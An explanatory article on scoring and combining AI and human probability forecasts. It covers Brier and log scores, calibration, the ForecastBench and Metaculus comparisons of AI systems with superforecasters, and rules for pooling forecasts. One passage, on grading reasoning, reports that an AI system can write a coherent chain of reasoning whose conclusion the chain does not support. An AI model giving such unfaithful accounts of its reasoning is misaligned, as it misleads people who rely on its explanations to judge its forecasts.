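# Combining AI and human forecasts when the AI may be better than the people who grade it

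## How forecasts are made, scored and graded

A probability forecast states how likely a defined event is to happen by a defined date, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a government falls before June. Some forecasts come from statistical models that use large amounts of numerical data. Others are judgmental, meaning that the forecaster weighs news, reports and past cases and then chooses a probability. Until recently only people made judgmental forecasts, but large language models, the AI behind chatbots, now make them too. An organisation that wants to know whether a treaty will pass or a supplier will fail can ask both people and models, but it then has to turn several probabilities into one. How it should do that depends on how good each source's forecasts are, so it needs a way to assess them.

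### From a question to a probability

A forecasting question needs an event, a date and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. The official finding is called the question's resolution. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that regularly puts new questions to AI systems and occasionally to people, gives an example from the forecasting website Metaculus. Will the Cavendish, the variety that dominates the banana trade, account for less than 50% of banana exports worldwide before 2035? A fungus is ravaging the plantations, and the plants are clones with no resistance to it. In July 2024 the site's users put the chance at 48%. The question resolves Yes if the share drops below half in any year from 2018 to 2034. "Will the banana industry collapse?" would be too vague, because two people could look at the same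 export statistics in 2035 and disagree about the answer. Another question in the benchmark asks whether the daily average temperature at Abbeville in northern France will be higher on some later date than on the day the forecast is due. Forecasters answer it for eight dates, ranging from about a week to ten years away, and the French weather service's published figure settles each one.

The best-known human forecasters are the superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how Tetlock spent years collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts, found them barely better than chance, and then identified a small group of people who were skilled. Forecasting research associates accuracy with starting from a comparison class,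 a set of similar past cases, and its base rate, the share of those cases in which the event occurred. For the banana, the forecaster might ask how often the leading variety of an export crop has lost its lead within a decade. (The Gros Michel, the Cavendish's predecessor, lost its lead to an earlier fungus.) The forecaster then adjusts for what is particular to this case, such as the speed of the disease and the prospects of a resistant plant, and revises as news arrives. Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters 20 random questions each and nine days to answer them. The superforecasters worked alone for about half that time, then saw one another's forecasts and reasons and could discuss them. The benchmark used the median answer as the group's forecast.

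An AI forecasting system is a language model together with the search, prompts and averaging steps that turn a question into a probability. Search supplies information about events after the model's training data ends. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that works in a loop. At each step the model writes down its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It then searches the web, reads a page, fetches a data series, or submits its forecast. Any new material is added to its context and the loop repeats, for at most ten steps. Separate runs on the same question can produce very different probabilities because their searches find different evidence, so by default the system averages five runs.

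The investment firm Bridgewater's system has two further parts, described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). In the first, several copies of the model research the question independently, and a supervisor model then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs extra searches to settle them. When the researchers only asked a model to read and weigh the individual forecasts, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average. Murphy tried a version of the supervisor on a different set of questions and it also did worse than a plain average, so its value is not settled. The second part is a statistical correction. Language models hedge, so a model may answer 60% when the true chance is about 85%. Platt scaling, a formula fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, pushes such answers towards 0 or 100%.

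### The Brier score and the log score

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The most common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The average over many questions runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. ForecastBench now also reports a Brier Index, which Murphy gives as 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score). Higher is better on this index, and answering 50% every time scores 50. The superforecasters' mean Brier score of 0.096 in the original ForecastBench study is equivalent to about 69 on this index.

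The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Here higher is better, and 0 is perfect. The 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. When extreme forecasts turn out wrong, the log score separates them more than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast scores higher by less than 0.01. If it does not, the log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, while the Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998.

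The choice between the Brier score and the log score can change which forecaster wins. If 97 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gave each event a 99.9% chance has a better Brier score than one who gave each 90% (0.030 against 0.034), but a worse log score (−0.21 against −0.17). Both rules are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score. An organisation that would be ruined by one confident mistake has reason to prefer the log score.

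Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster expects its best score when it reports what it believes. Many sensible-looking rules are not. One such rule scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, Metaculus calculates that an honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out that if absolute error replaces squared error, the best report is 100% whenever the forecaster thinks the event more likely than not.

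The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let the forecaster believe that the event has probability q, and let it report p. With probability q it expects the penalty (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q the penalty p². So

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The other term is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes 80% expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 80%, 0.17 from reporting 90% and about 0.20 from reporting 99%. For the log score, setting the derivative of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) to zero also gives p = q.

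If q is the true chance instead of the belief, the same equation shows that an inaccurate forecast worsens the expected score by the squared distance between the forecast and q. Properness assumes that the forecaster cares only about its expected score, which may not hold if there is a prize for first place or the forecaster has a stake in the decision.

### Calibration and telling events apart

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau because forecasters were "playing the system", choosing forecasts for their effect on the marks instead of saying what they expected. Brier's example was ten forecasts of rain, over a stretch when it rained three times. A forecaster with no idea which days would be wet could do no better than to say 30% every time, for a mean score of 0.21 in today's form. (Brier's own formula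 adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large.)

That forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. But the forecasts can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) makes the same point about forecasts that repeat the long-run average for the season. These are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that their probabilities are not close to 0% or 100%. The forecaster lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. The mean Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It equals the score of the base-rate forecast (here 0.21),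 plus a calibration error, minus a term for discrimination.

| Forecasts over ten days, three of them wet | Mean Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on four days, three of them wet; 0% on six dry days | 0.075 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 60% on the three wet days; 40% on the seven dry days | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The forecaster in the bottom row separates wet days from dry ones perfectly but still scores worse than the one above, because the forecasts are too close to 50%. This is easy to correct. Anyone who has seen enough of that forecaster's record can read 60% as "certain" and 40% as "no chance", and Platt scaling applies a milder version of this correction to a language model that hedges. No such correction can help a forecaster who says 30% every day, because the forecasts are the same on wet days and dry ones. So an organisation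 deciding how much to rely on a source should worry more about poor discrimination than poor calibration, as long as it has past outcomes from which to learn the correction.

### Who or what does the grading

Everything so far has assumed that the outcome is known. Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't require anyone to understand the forecasts, so the Brier score would still work for a system far better than any human. But outcomes are noisy and can take a long time to arrive. Suppose many events each have a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Although a ten-point error is not small, the worse forecaster scores better whenever the event fails to happen, which is 30% of the time. The better forecaster leads by 0.01 per question on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes around 340 independent questions before the average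 lead is twice its standard error.

Differences between questions add to the noise. Murphy attributes 62% of the variance in performance to how hard the question was, so scores mean little unless the competitors answered the same questions. Some questions also take longer to resolve than others, and the banana question may stay open until the end of 2034. If a company asks how a product would sell in Brazil and then decides not to launch it, nobody can ever score that forecast.

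An AI can be tested without waiting for new questions to resolve, by giving it questions that have already resolved and hiding everything published after the supposed date of the forecast. Hiding all of it is hard. Alur and colleagues audited their own search results and estimated that about 1.65% revealed later information. Even without such leaks, the test covers only questions that resolved quickly enough to be included. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether good calibration on short, well-specified questions carries over to distant, vaguely defined ones.

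Other forecasters can stand in for a missing outcome. While a prediction-market question is unresolved, ForecastBench scores each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues defend this on the ground that crowds tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches, and for forecasters who are clearly worse than the crowd it works well, with none of the luck of a single outcome. For a forecaster better than the crowd it goes wrong. If the crowd says 60% and the true chance is 80%, the forecaster who says 80% takes a penalty of 0.04 and one who copies the crowd takes none. (The Peer score on Metaculus is a different thing. It compares a forecaster's log score with everyone else's, but only after the outcome is in, so a superior forecaster does get credit.)

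People can also read the reasoning behind a forecast and judge whether it is sound. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, using written rationales from a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Human ratings of a rationale had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast it accompanied. When a language model checked the same texts for sixty reasoning patterns, such as the use of base rates, the correlation was 0.23. The human raters favored longer rationales, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, but forecasts with longer rationales were practically no more accurate.

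These figures understate how well readers judge forecasts. A single outcome is so noisy that no grader could correlate strongly with it. Over a forecaster's whole season, human ratings reached a correlation of 0.40, against 0.50 for the language model. In a second, more recent data set, people's ratings of helpfulness did about as well as the model on single forecasts. For strong AI forecasters, it matters more that the sixty patterns identified likely poor forecasters more reliably than they separated the very best from the merely good, because the leading AI systems are now at that upper end.

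Using an AI to grade the reasoning may not solve this problem. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a language model marked the reasoning behind AI forecasts on five criteria, from the choice of sources to the handling of uncertainty, and human raters who marked 170 of them gave similar scores. But two readers can agree and both be wrong about the future. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the forecast was made. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI system can write a coherent chain of reasoning and reach a conclusion that the chain does not support, which is particularly hard to detect while the outcome is unknown. A reader can catch a missing base rate or a misread resolution rule, but one who would have said 60% has much less to go on in deciding whether an AI's 80% reflects better information or a mistake.

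So an AI can be better than two of its graders, the crowd and the reader, but not better than the outcome, which usually arrives after the decision. There is also no settled track record to rely on. In October 2026 Harford put the best specialised AI systems at 68.8 on the ForecastBench index and the typical superforecaster at 68.9, but the superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024. A developer may also replace the model inside an AI system before the questions it answered have resolved. A manager with a contract to sign on Friday still has to settle on one number when a trusted analyst's forecast is 40% and an AI system's is 65%.

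## Whether AI systems now forecast better than the best people

The best evidence on whether AI systems forecast better than the best people comes from live comparisons, in which both sides forecast before anyone knows the outcome. In the two main ones, ForecastBench and Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments, the leading AI systems perform about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but neither shows that AI is ahead. If the remaining gap is as small as it looks, finding out which side is better would take years of questions.

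### Why the comparison has to be live

In 2025 Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater reported that their system did about as well as the superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. No live comparison had yet shown this, and the questions they used had already resolved. The weakness of such a test, called a backtest, is that the AI may find out the answer.

One way a model can get the answer to a test question is through its training data. Alur and colleagues give the example of a 2023 benchmark that asks who will win the 2024 US presidential election. Any model whose training data runs into 2025 has been trained on the result. Testers can avoid this by using only questions about events that happened after the training data ends.

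Search is harder to control. A web page that first appeared before the supposed forecast date may contain a later update or a sidebar of recent headlines, and search engines sometimes get dates wrong. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results revealed later information, but a system can read many results for a single question. If it read 20 and the leaks fell at random, about 28% of questions would include at least one leak. The real share is probably lower because leaks are likely to cluster on the same questions, and many leaks wouldn't settle the answer. Even so, leaks on a minority of questions can make an AI system appear to match the best people. If a system with a true mean Brier score of 0.113 got the answer to 15% of its questions from leaks, it would score 0.096, the same as the superforecasters in the original ForecastBench study.

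Alur and colleagues built software to detect leaks and concluded that their result stood. They also tested their system on prediction-market questions that were still open, where no leak is possible, and its forecasts were competitive with the market price. That sample was small, though, and the test did not include superforecasters. A backtest can only use human forecasts collected at the time, because nobody can ask people afterwards what they would have said.

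### ForecastBench

ForecastBench's questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, a model can't have seen the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, like the one about the temperature at Abbeville, which software generates from sources such as Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and a database of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, like the one about bananas, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgment about one-off events. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

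The superforecasters and the current AI systems have answered different questions. The 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering new rounds of questions since. Some questions are much easier than others. Harford contrasts an easy one, whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, with a harder one, whether Vladimir Putin will still be Russia's president at the end of 2030. The benchmark adjusts for this by subtracting an estimate of the question's difficulty from each Brier score.

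For market questions, the benchmark estimates difficulty as the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recomputed the adjusted scores from the benchmark's public data and code. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The superforecasters' mean Brier score on those questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative score means they beat the market. The best AI system, from the company Cassi, scored −0.0220 on later questions. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well models did on them.

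AI systems have quickly narrowed the gap with the best human forecasters. In 2024 Karger and colleagues found that the best models did about as well as the median member of the public and significantly worse than superforecasters. A year later Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By January 2026 the gap was 0.017 Brier points, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds equated to about a year's progress in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They extrapolated to parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Most people in a February 2026 survey, discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, expected a longer wait. The median superforecaster thought that AI would beat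 the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Two systems from xAI and one from Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value does not prove equality, because a small or noisy sample can produce one even when there is a real difference. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

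It also reported that Cassi's system had become the first AI to overtake the superforecasters on market questions. That lead could easily be luck, because the difference between the two adjusted scores is 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012 when calculated from the intervals that Dominus gives. The evidence is stronger on dataset questions, where AI systems caught up with the superforecasters in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions.

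These scores are comparable only when they come from the same date. In April 2026 the superforecasters scored 80.3 on the market-question index and the best AI scored 75.8. In August the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The benchmark computes the index by adding the average difficulty of all resolved market questions back to the adjusted score, and Dominus calculates that this average rose by 37% as harder questions resolved. The change in order was real, however, and it came on 29 June, when a new version of Cassi's system, dated 10 May, completed the 50-day wait before new entries appear.

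In October, the leading specialised AI systems were 0.1 points behind the superforecasters on the overall index. Harford gives scores of 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning, so a manager who types a question into a chatbot should not expect the accuracy of Cassi's system.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in October Harford reported that it was still gathering forecasts. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July result for its claim that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people.

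### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, replied in *Not So Fast* eight days after the institute's announcement. Its main objection is that the institute compares a continuously improving AI with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The institute had already said that its statistical method for comparing the two "grows less reliable over time".

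The passage of time matters to the extent that beating the market by a given amount has become easier or harder. Dominus found that the average forecaster gains more on the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%, so a set with more uncertain questions could make the forecasters who answered it look better. But when Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to match the later mix of market prices, their score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This is reassuring, though the check doesn't account for changes in subject matter or in the quality of the markets.

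Good Judgment also objects to how the people worked. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it says that each question got about eight superforecasters, while even its smallest commissions use at least 16, and that they did not work in teams or update their forecasts. It cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. Its description of the superforecasters as working "largely alone" is slightly overstated, because they could see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine days. The AI systems can't update their forecasts on market questions either. But Good Judgment is right that the benchmark has not tested a full team that follows a question for months, so a client who pays for such a team can't learn from ForecastBench whether an AI would do as well.

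Good Judgment's objection to the questions is harder to answer. Developers know which databases the dataset questions come from and can train for them. Many market questions, like the dataset questions, can be approached with statistics. Good Judgment's examples are whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Its clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. The company also suspects that some AI systems do well on market questions mostly by repeating the market's price.

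Some independent evidence suggests that AI does worse on other kinds of question. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Researchers told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Alexander also says that the best people and the best AI systems have both been too cautious about AI progress every year, and cites the summer of 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year.

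Several superforecasters in the February survey objected that developers enter many systems and, as one superforecaster put it, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 systems were all exactly as good as the superforecasters and their luck was independent, the top one would on average appear to lead by almost two standard errors. Something like this happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models passed the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By April, three of them had fallen back as more questions resolved. Chance is less likely to explain the July result, in which systems from several developers came close to the superforecasters at once.

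Good Judgment argues that people still have an edge, citing a *Financial Times* backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI system only matched the market, while Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but it holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the backtest covers little more than a dozen decisions. A forecast of 100% also gets the best possible score when it is right, but an infinitely bad log score if it is wrong.

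The institute is responding to the criticism with the new superforecaster round and new dataset questions. Good Judgment has said that the round will "merely reset the clock" if it follows the old design. It would prefer a continuing contest on questions from real decision-makers, in which forecasters can update their forecasts.

### Ten Pros against ten bots

FutureEval, which Metaculus has run since 2024, avoids the problem of the old baseline. Each season a new panel of Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, answers some of the same questions as the AI systems, or bots, at about the same time. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. About a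 third of the shared questions required a number or a choice among several options instead of a yes or no.

The Pros had three days for each question and could read and comment on one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. Using the questions both groups answered would have selected some bots that were just lucky on those questions, and the bot team would have looked better than it was. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

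The head-to-head score is a difference in log scores:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened ÷ Pro team's probability for what happened).

If the bots forecast 65% and the Pros forecast 60%, the bots gain 8 points if the event happens and lose 13 if it doesn't. An average score of zero means the teams are tied.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
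|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval was calculated from the two-sided p-value of 0.935. The Pros clearly won three of the first four seasons. They had no clear lead in either 2026 season, and the change between spring and summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

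This improvement was faster than some supporters of AI forecasting had expected. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blog post that prompted the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement, extrapolated from an earlier Metaculus graph and put the best AI systems at about 31 points against the Pros' 36, with parity about six months away. Good Judgment's reply said that Metaculus' Pros had led "by a large margin" in all of the competitions, which is true of the seasons up to mid-2025 but not of spring 2026.

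Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer only four did, though Pros took six of the top ten places. One possible reason Pros do better is that they can see one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already reflects some of what the others know, while each bot works alone. Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than the comparison between the teams, because there are more competitors who could be ranked wrongly.

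These results do not compare AI with unaided people. Top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). If the Pros do too, ten experts with AI tools and three days now forecast about as well as ten bots with ninety minutes. That may matter more to an organisation paying for forecasts than who is slightly ahead.

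### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete directly with people. The best bot finished 25th in the contest that ended in June 2025, according to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In that summer's contest, a system from the startup Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten. A system from another startup, Preseen, came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer 2026 Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places.

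These standings are easy to overinterpret. Wilson, who runs Metaculus' comparisons of people and AI, cautioned in 2025 that the contest had only about 60 questions and that most entrants were amateurs. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls the standings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The standings do show that strong amateurs can no longer count on beating the bots. Metaculus says the current Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

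### How many questions a verdict needs

The spring 2026 result allows a rough estimate of how long it would take to settle the matter. The 95% interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, is 7.24 points wide. Dividing half of that by 1.96 gives a standard error of 1.85 points for the average over 99 questions. Multiplying the standard error by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18.4 points per question, nearly fifteen times the 1.25-point gap Metaculus was trying to measure.

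To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a tournament needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.4 ÷ d)²

questions. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detection to 80%. For a gap of 1.25 points, n is about 1,700. The table converts this into time, assuming that Metaculus goes on running three seasons a year with 99 shared questions in each.

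| True gap in points | If one side gives 70% to what happens, the other gives | Questions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | about 110 | about one season |
| 2.5 | 68.3% | about 420 | a year and a half |
| 1.25 | 69.1% | about 1,700 | nearly six years |
| 0.26 | 69.8% | about 39,000 | over 130 years |

The numbers are approximate because the noise differs between seasons. The summer interval is wider than the spring one. If summer also had about 100 shared questions, its noise would raise the number of questions needed to detect a 1.25-point gap to about 5,000.

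Waiting six years for 17 seasons of results will not give a clear answer, because bot makers can replace their models even within a season, and the total would mostly describe systems that no one uses any more. It is also unsafe to wait for the first season in which the bots win significantly. If the two teams were exactly equal, the bots would still have a 2.5% chance of a significant win each season, and about a 35% chance of at least one over 17 seasons. Metaculus could get an answer sooner by asking more questions each season, but the Pros cannot handle thousands at little cost, as the bots can.

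ForecastBench is limited instead by its human data. Its AI systems answer hundreds of new questions in every round, but the superforecasters' score on market questions rests on 57 of them. That score has a standard error of about 0.009, which will hardly shrink however many questions the AI systems answer. To have an 80% chance of showing a significant lead on market questions, an AI would have to be truly better than the superforecasters by about 0.024 Brier points. It would then be beating the market by 0.041, more than half of the market's own average error of 0.077. An AI could therefore be usefully better than the superforecasters without showing a significant lead. Only new human forecasts can fix this, so the size of the new superforecaster round matters as well as its design.

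If the AI moves well ahead, proof will come much sooner. A five-point lead would probably show up in a season or two of FutureEval, so a long wait without a verdict makes a large gap in either direction unlikely. The two 2026 seasons, weighted by their precision, average about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. When the Pro team gives 70% to what happens, that interval corresponds to the bot team typically giving it between 67% and 71.5%.

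That is close enough for most purposes, but it is an average over questions on which the two teams usually agreed fairly well. The manager's two forecasts, 40% and 65%, are much further apart. On the FutureEval scale, the AI would gain 49 points if the event happened and lose 54 if it didn't, compared with a standard deviation of 18 in spring. The manager can't tell from a tie on average which forecast is better in such a case, and the tie is not a good reason to discard either one.

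## Rules for turning several probabilities into one

The manager with forecasts of 40% and 65% would get between 52% and 56% from any of the usual combination rules, at least if the event's prior probability was 50%. The rules give similar answers here because the two forecasts lie on either side of 50%. They differ more when both forecasts lie on the same side. If the AI system gives 90% and the analyst gives 60%, the combined forecast can be anything from 75% to 93%, depending on the rule. The right answer depends mostly on how much of their evidence the two forecasters share.

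### The usual rules

Statisticians call a probability computed from several forecasts a pool. The linear pool is the plain average,

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n,

where p₁ to pₙ are the forecasts. For 90% and 60% it gives 75%. (Every rule here also has a weighted version, for sources of unequal quality.)

The Brier score of the average of two forecasts is lower, and so better, than the average of their Brier scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If the AI's forecast is 0.9 and the analyst's is 0.6, the improvement is 0.3² ÷ 4 = 0.0225. If the event happens, the AI scores 0.01 and the analyst 0.16, an average of 0.085, while their averaged forecast scores 0.0625. The improvement is the same if the event doesn't happen. But this only shows that averaging beats picking a forecaster at random. Someone who knew which forecaster was better might do better by using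 that forecaster alone.

The median is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two when the number of forecasts is even. With two forecasts, it's the same as the linear pool.

The log-odds pool works with odds, p ÷ (1 − p), instead of probabilities. A forecast of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 60% is 1.5 to 1. The rule averages the natural logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability:

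ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = average of ln(pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)).

Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. For forecasts of 90% and 60%, this gives √(9 × 1.5) = 3.67 to 1, or 79%. The result is higher than the linear pool's 75% because confident forecasts have more influence when log odds are averaged. The same change in probability moves the log odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them.

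That also makes the log-odds pool more vulnerable to a single extreme forecast. If a second analyst says 1%, the median falls to 60%, the linear pool to 50% and the log-odds pool to 34%. A forecast of exactly 0% would make the pooled forecast 0% whatever the others said, so anyone using this rule needs to limit forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99%.

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from 50%. The usual method multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor d greater than 1, which is the same as raising the pooled odds to the power d.

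| Rule | Calculation for 90% and 60% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool or median | (0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 2 | 75% |
| Log-odds pool | √(9 × 1.5) = 3.67 to 1 | 79% |
| Log-odds pool, extremized with d = 1.5 | 3.67^1.5 = 7.0 to 1 | 88% |
| Bayes' rule, independent evidence, even starting odds | 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1 | 93% |

### How much evidence the forecasters share

Bayes' rule updates a probability on new evidence by multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If both forecasters started from even odds, the AI's evidence must have had a ratio of 9 and the analyst's a ratio of 1.5. If they also saw entirely separate evidence, someone who had seen all of it would multiply the two ratios and get odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93%. This is higher than either forecast, so no average can produce it. Extremizing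 the log-odds pool with d = 2 gives the same result.

If both forecasters instead read the same reports and disagree only about what they imply, multiplying counts the reports twice. A number between 60% and 90% is then more reasonable.

Most real cases lie in between. If each forecaster has interpreted its evidence correctly, and the parts they don't share are independent, then

combined odds = AI's odds × analyst's odds ÷ odds justified by what both know.

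What both know includes the base rate. The same two forecasts can therefore lead to very different answers:

| Probability justified by shared knowledge alone | Combined forecast from 90% and 60% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 60% | 90% |
| 75% | 82% |
| 90% | 60% |

If shared knowledge alone justifies 60%, the analyst has nothing to add and the answer is the AI's 90%. If shared knowledge justifies 90%, the AI has nothing to add, but the analyst knows something that counts against the event, so the answer is the analyst's 60%. An organisation can't tell which case applies from the two probabilities alone, so it has to ask both forecasters what base rate they started from and what evidence moved them. The manager's case is just as sensitive to these details. If the base rate is 20% and separate evidence moved the analyst to 40% and the AI to 65%, the combined forecast is 83%.

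For the same reason, extremizing away from 50% can move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that, strictly, the adjustment should move the forecast away from the prior probability. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5%, and two forecasters with separate evidence both say 20%. Each has found reason to think the event more likely than usual, and their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 54%. Ordinary extremizing with d = 1.5 would lower the forecast to 11%.

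Ten runs of the same AI system are not independent, because they use the same model and find many of the same articles. If each run gives a probability of 60%, multiplying the odds as if the evidence were independent would give 98%, which is absurdly high.

### Why averages come out too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts, called a linear pool, is uncalibrated unless the forecasts are identical. Suppose that an event has a 50% chance of happening, and that two forecasters each get a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each says 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and each is perfectly calibrated. When they disagree, the pool is 50%, and the event happens half the time. When both say 80%, the pool is also 80%, but it is underconfident because the event happens 94% of the time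 when two separate clues agree.

A short derivation for two forecasters shows why this always happens. Let y be the outcome (1 or 0) and m the average of the forecasts p₁ and p₂. Since p₁ is calibrated, the outcome averages p₁ whenever the forecast is p₁, so the average of p₁y equals the average of p₁². The same holds for p₂. Multiplying out then gives

average of m(y − m) = ¼ × average of (p₁ − p₂)².

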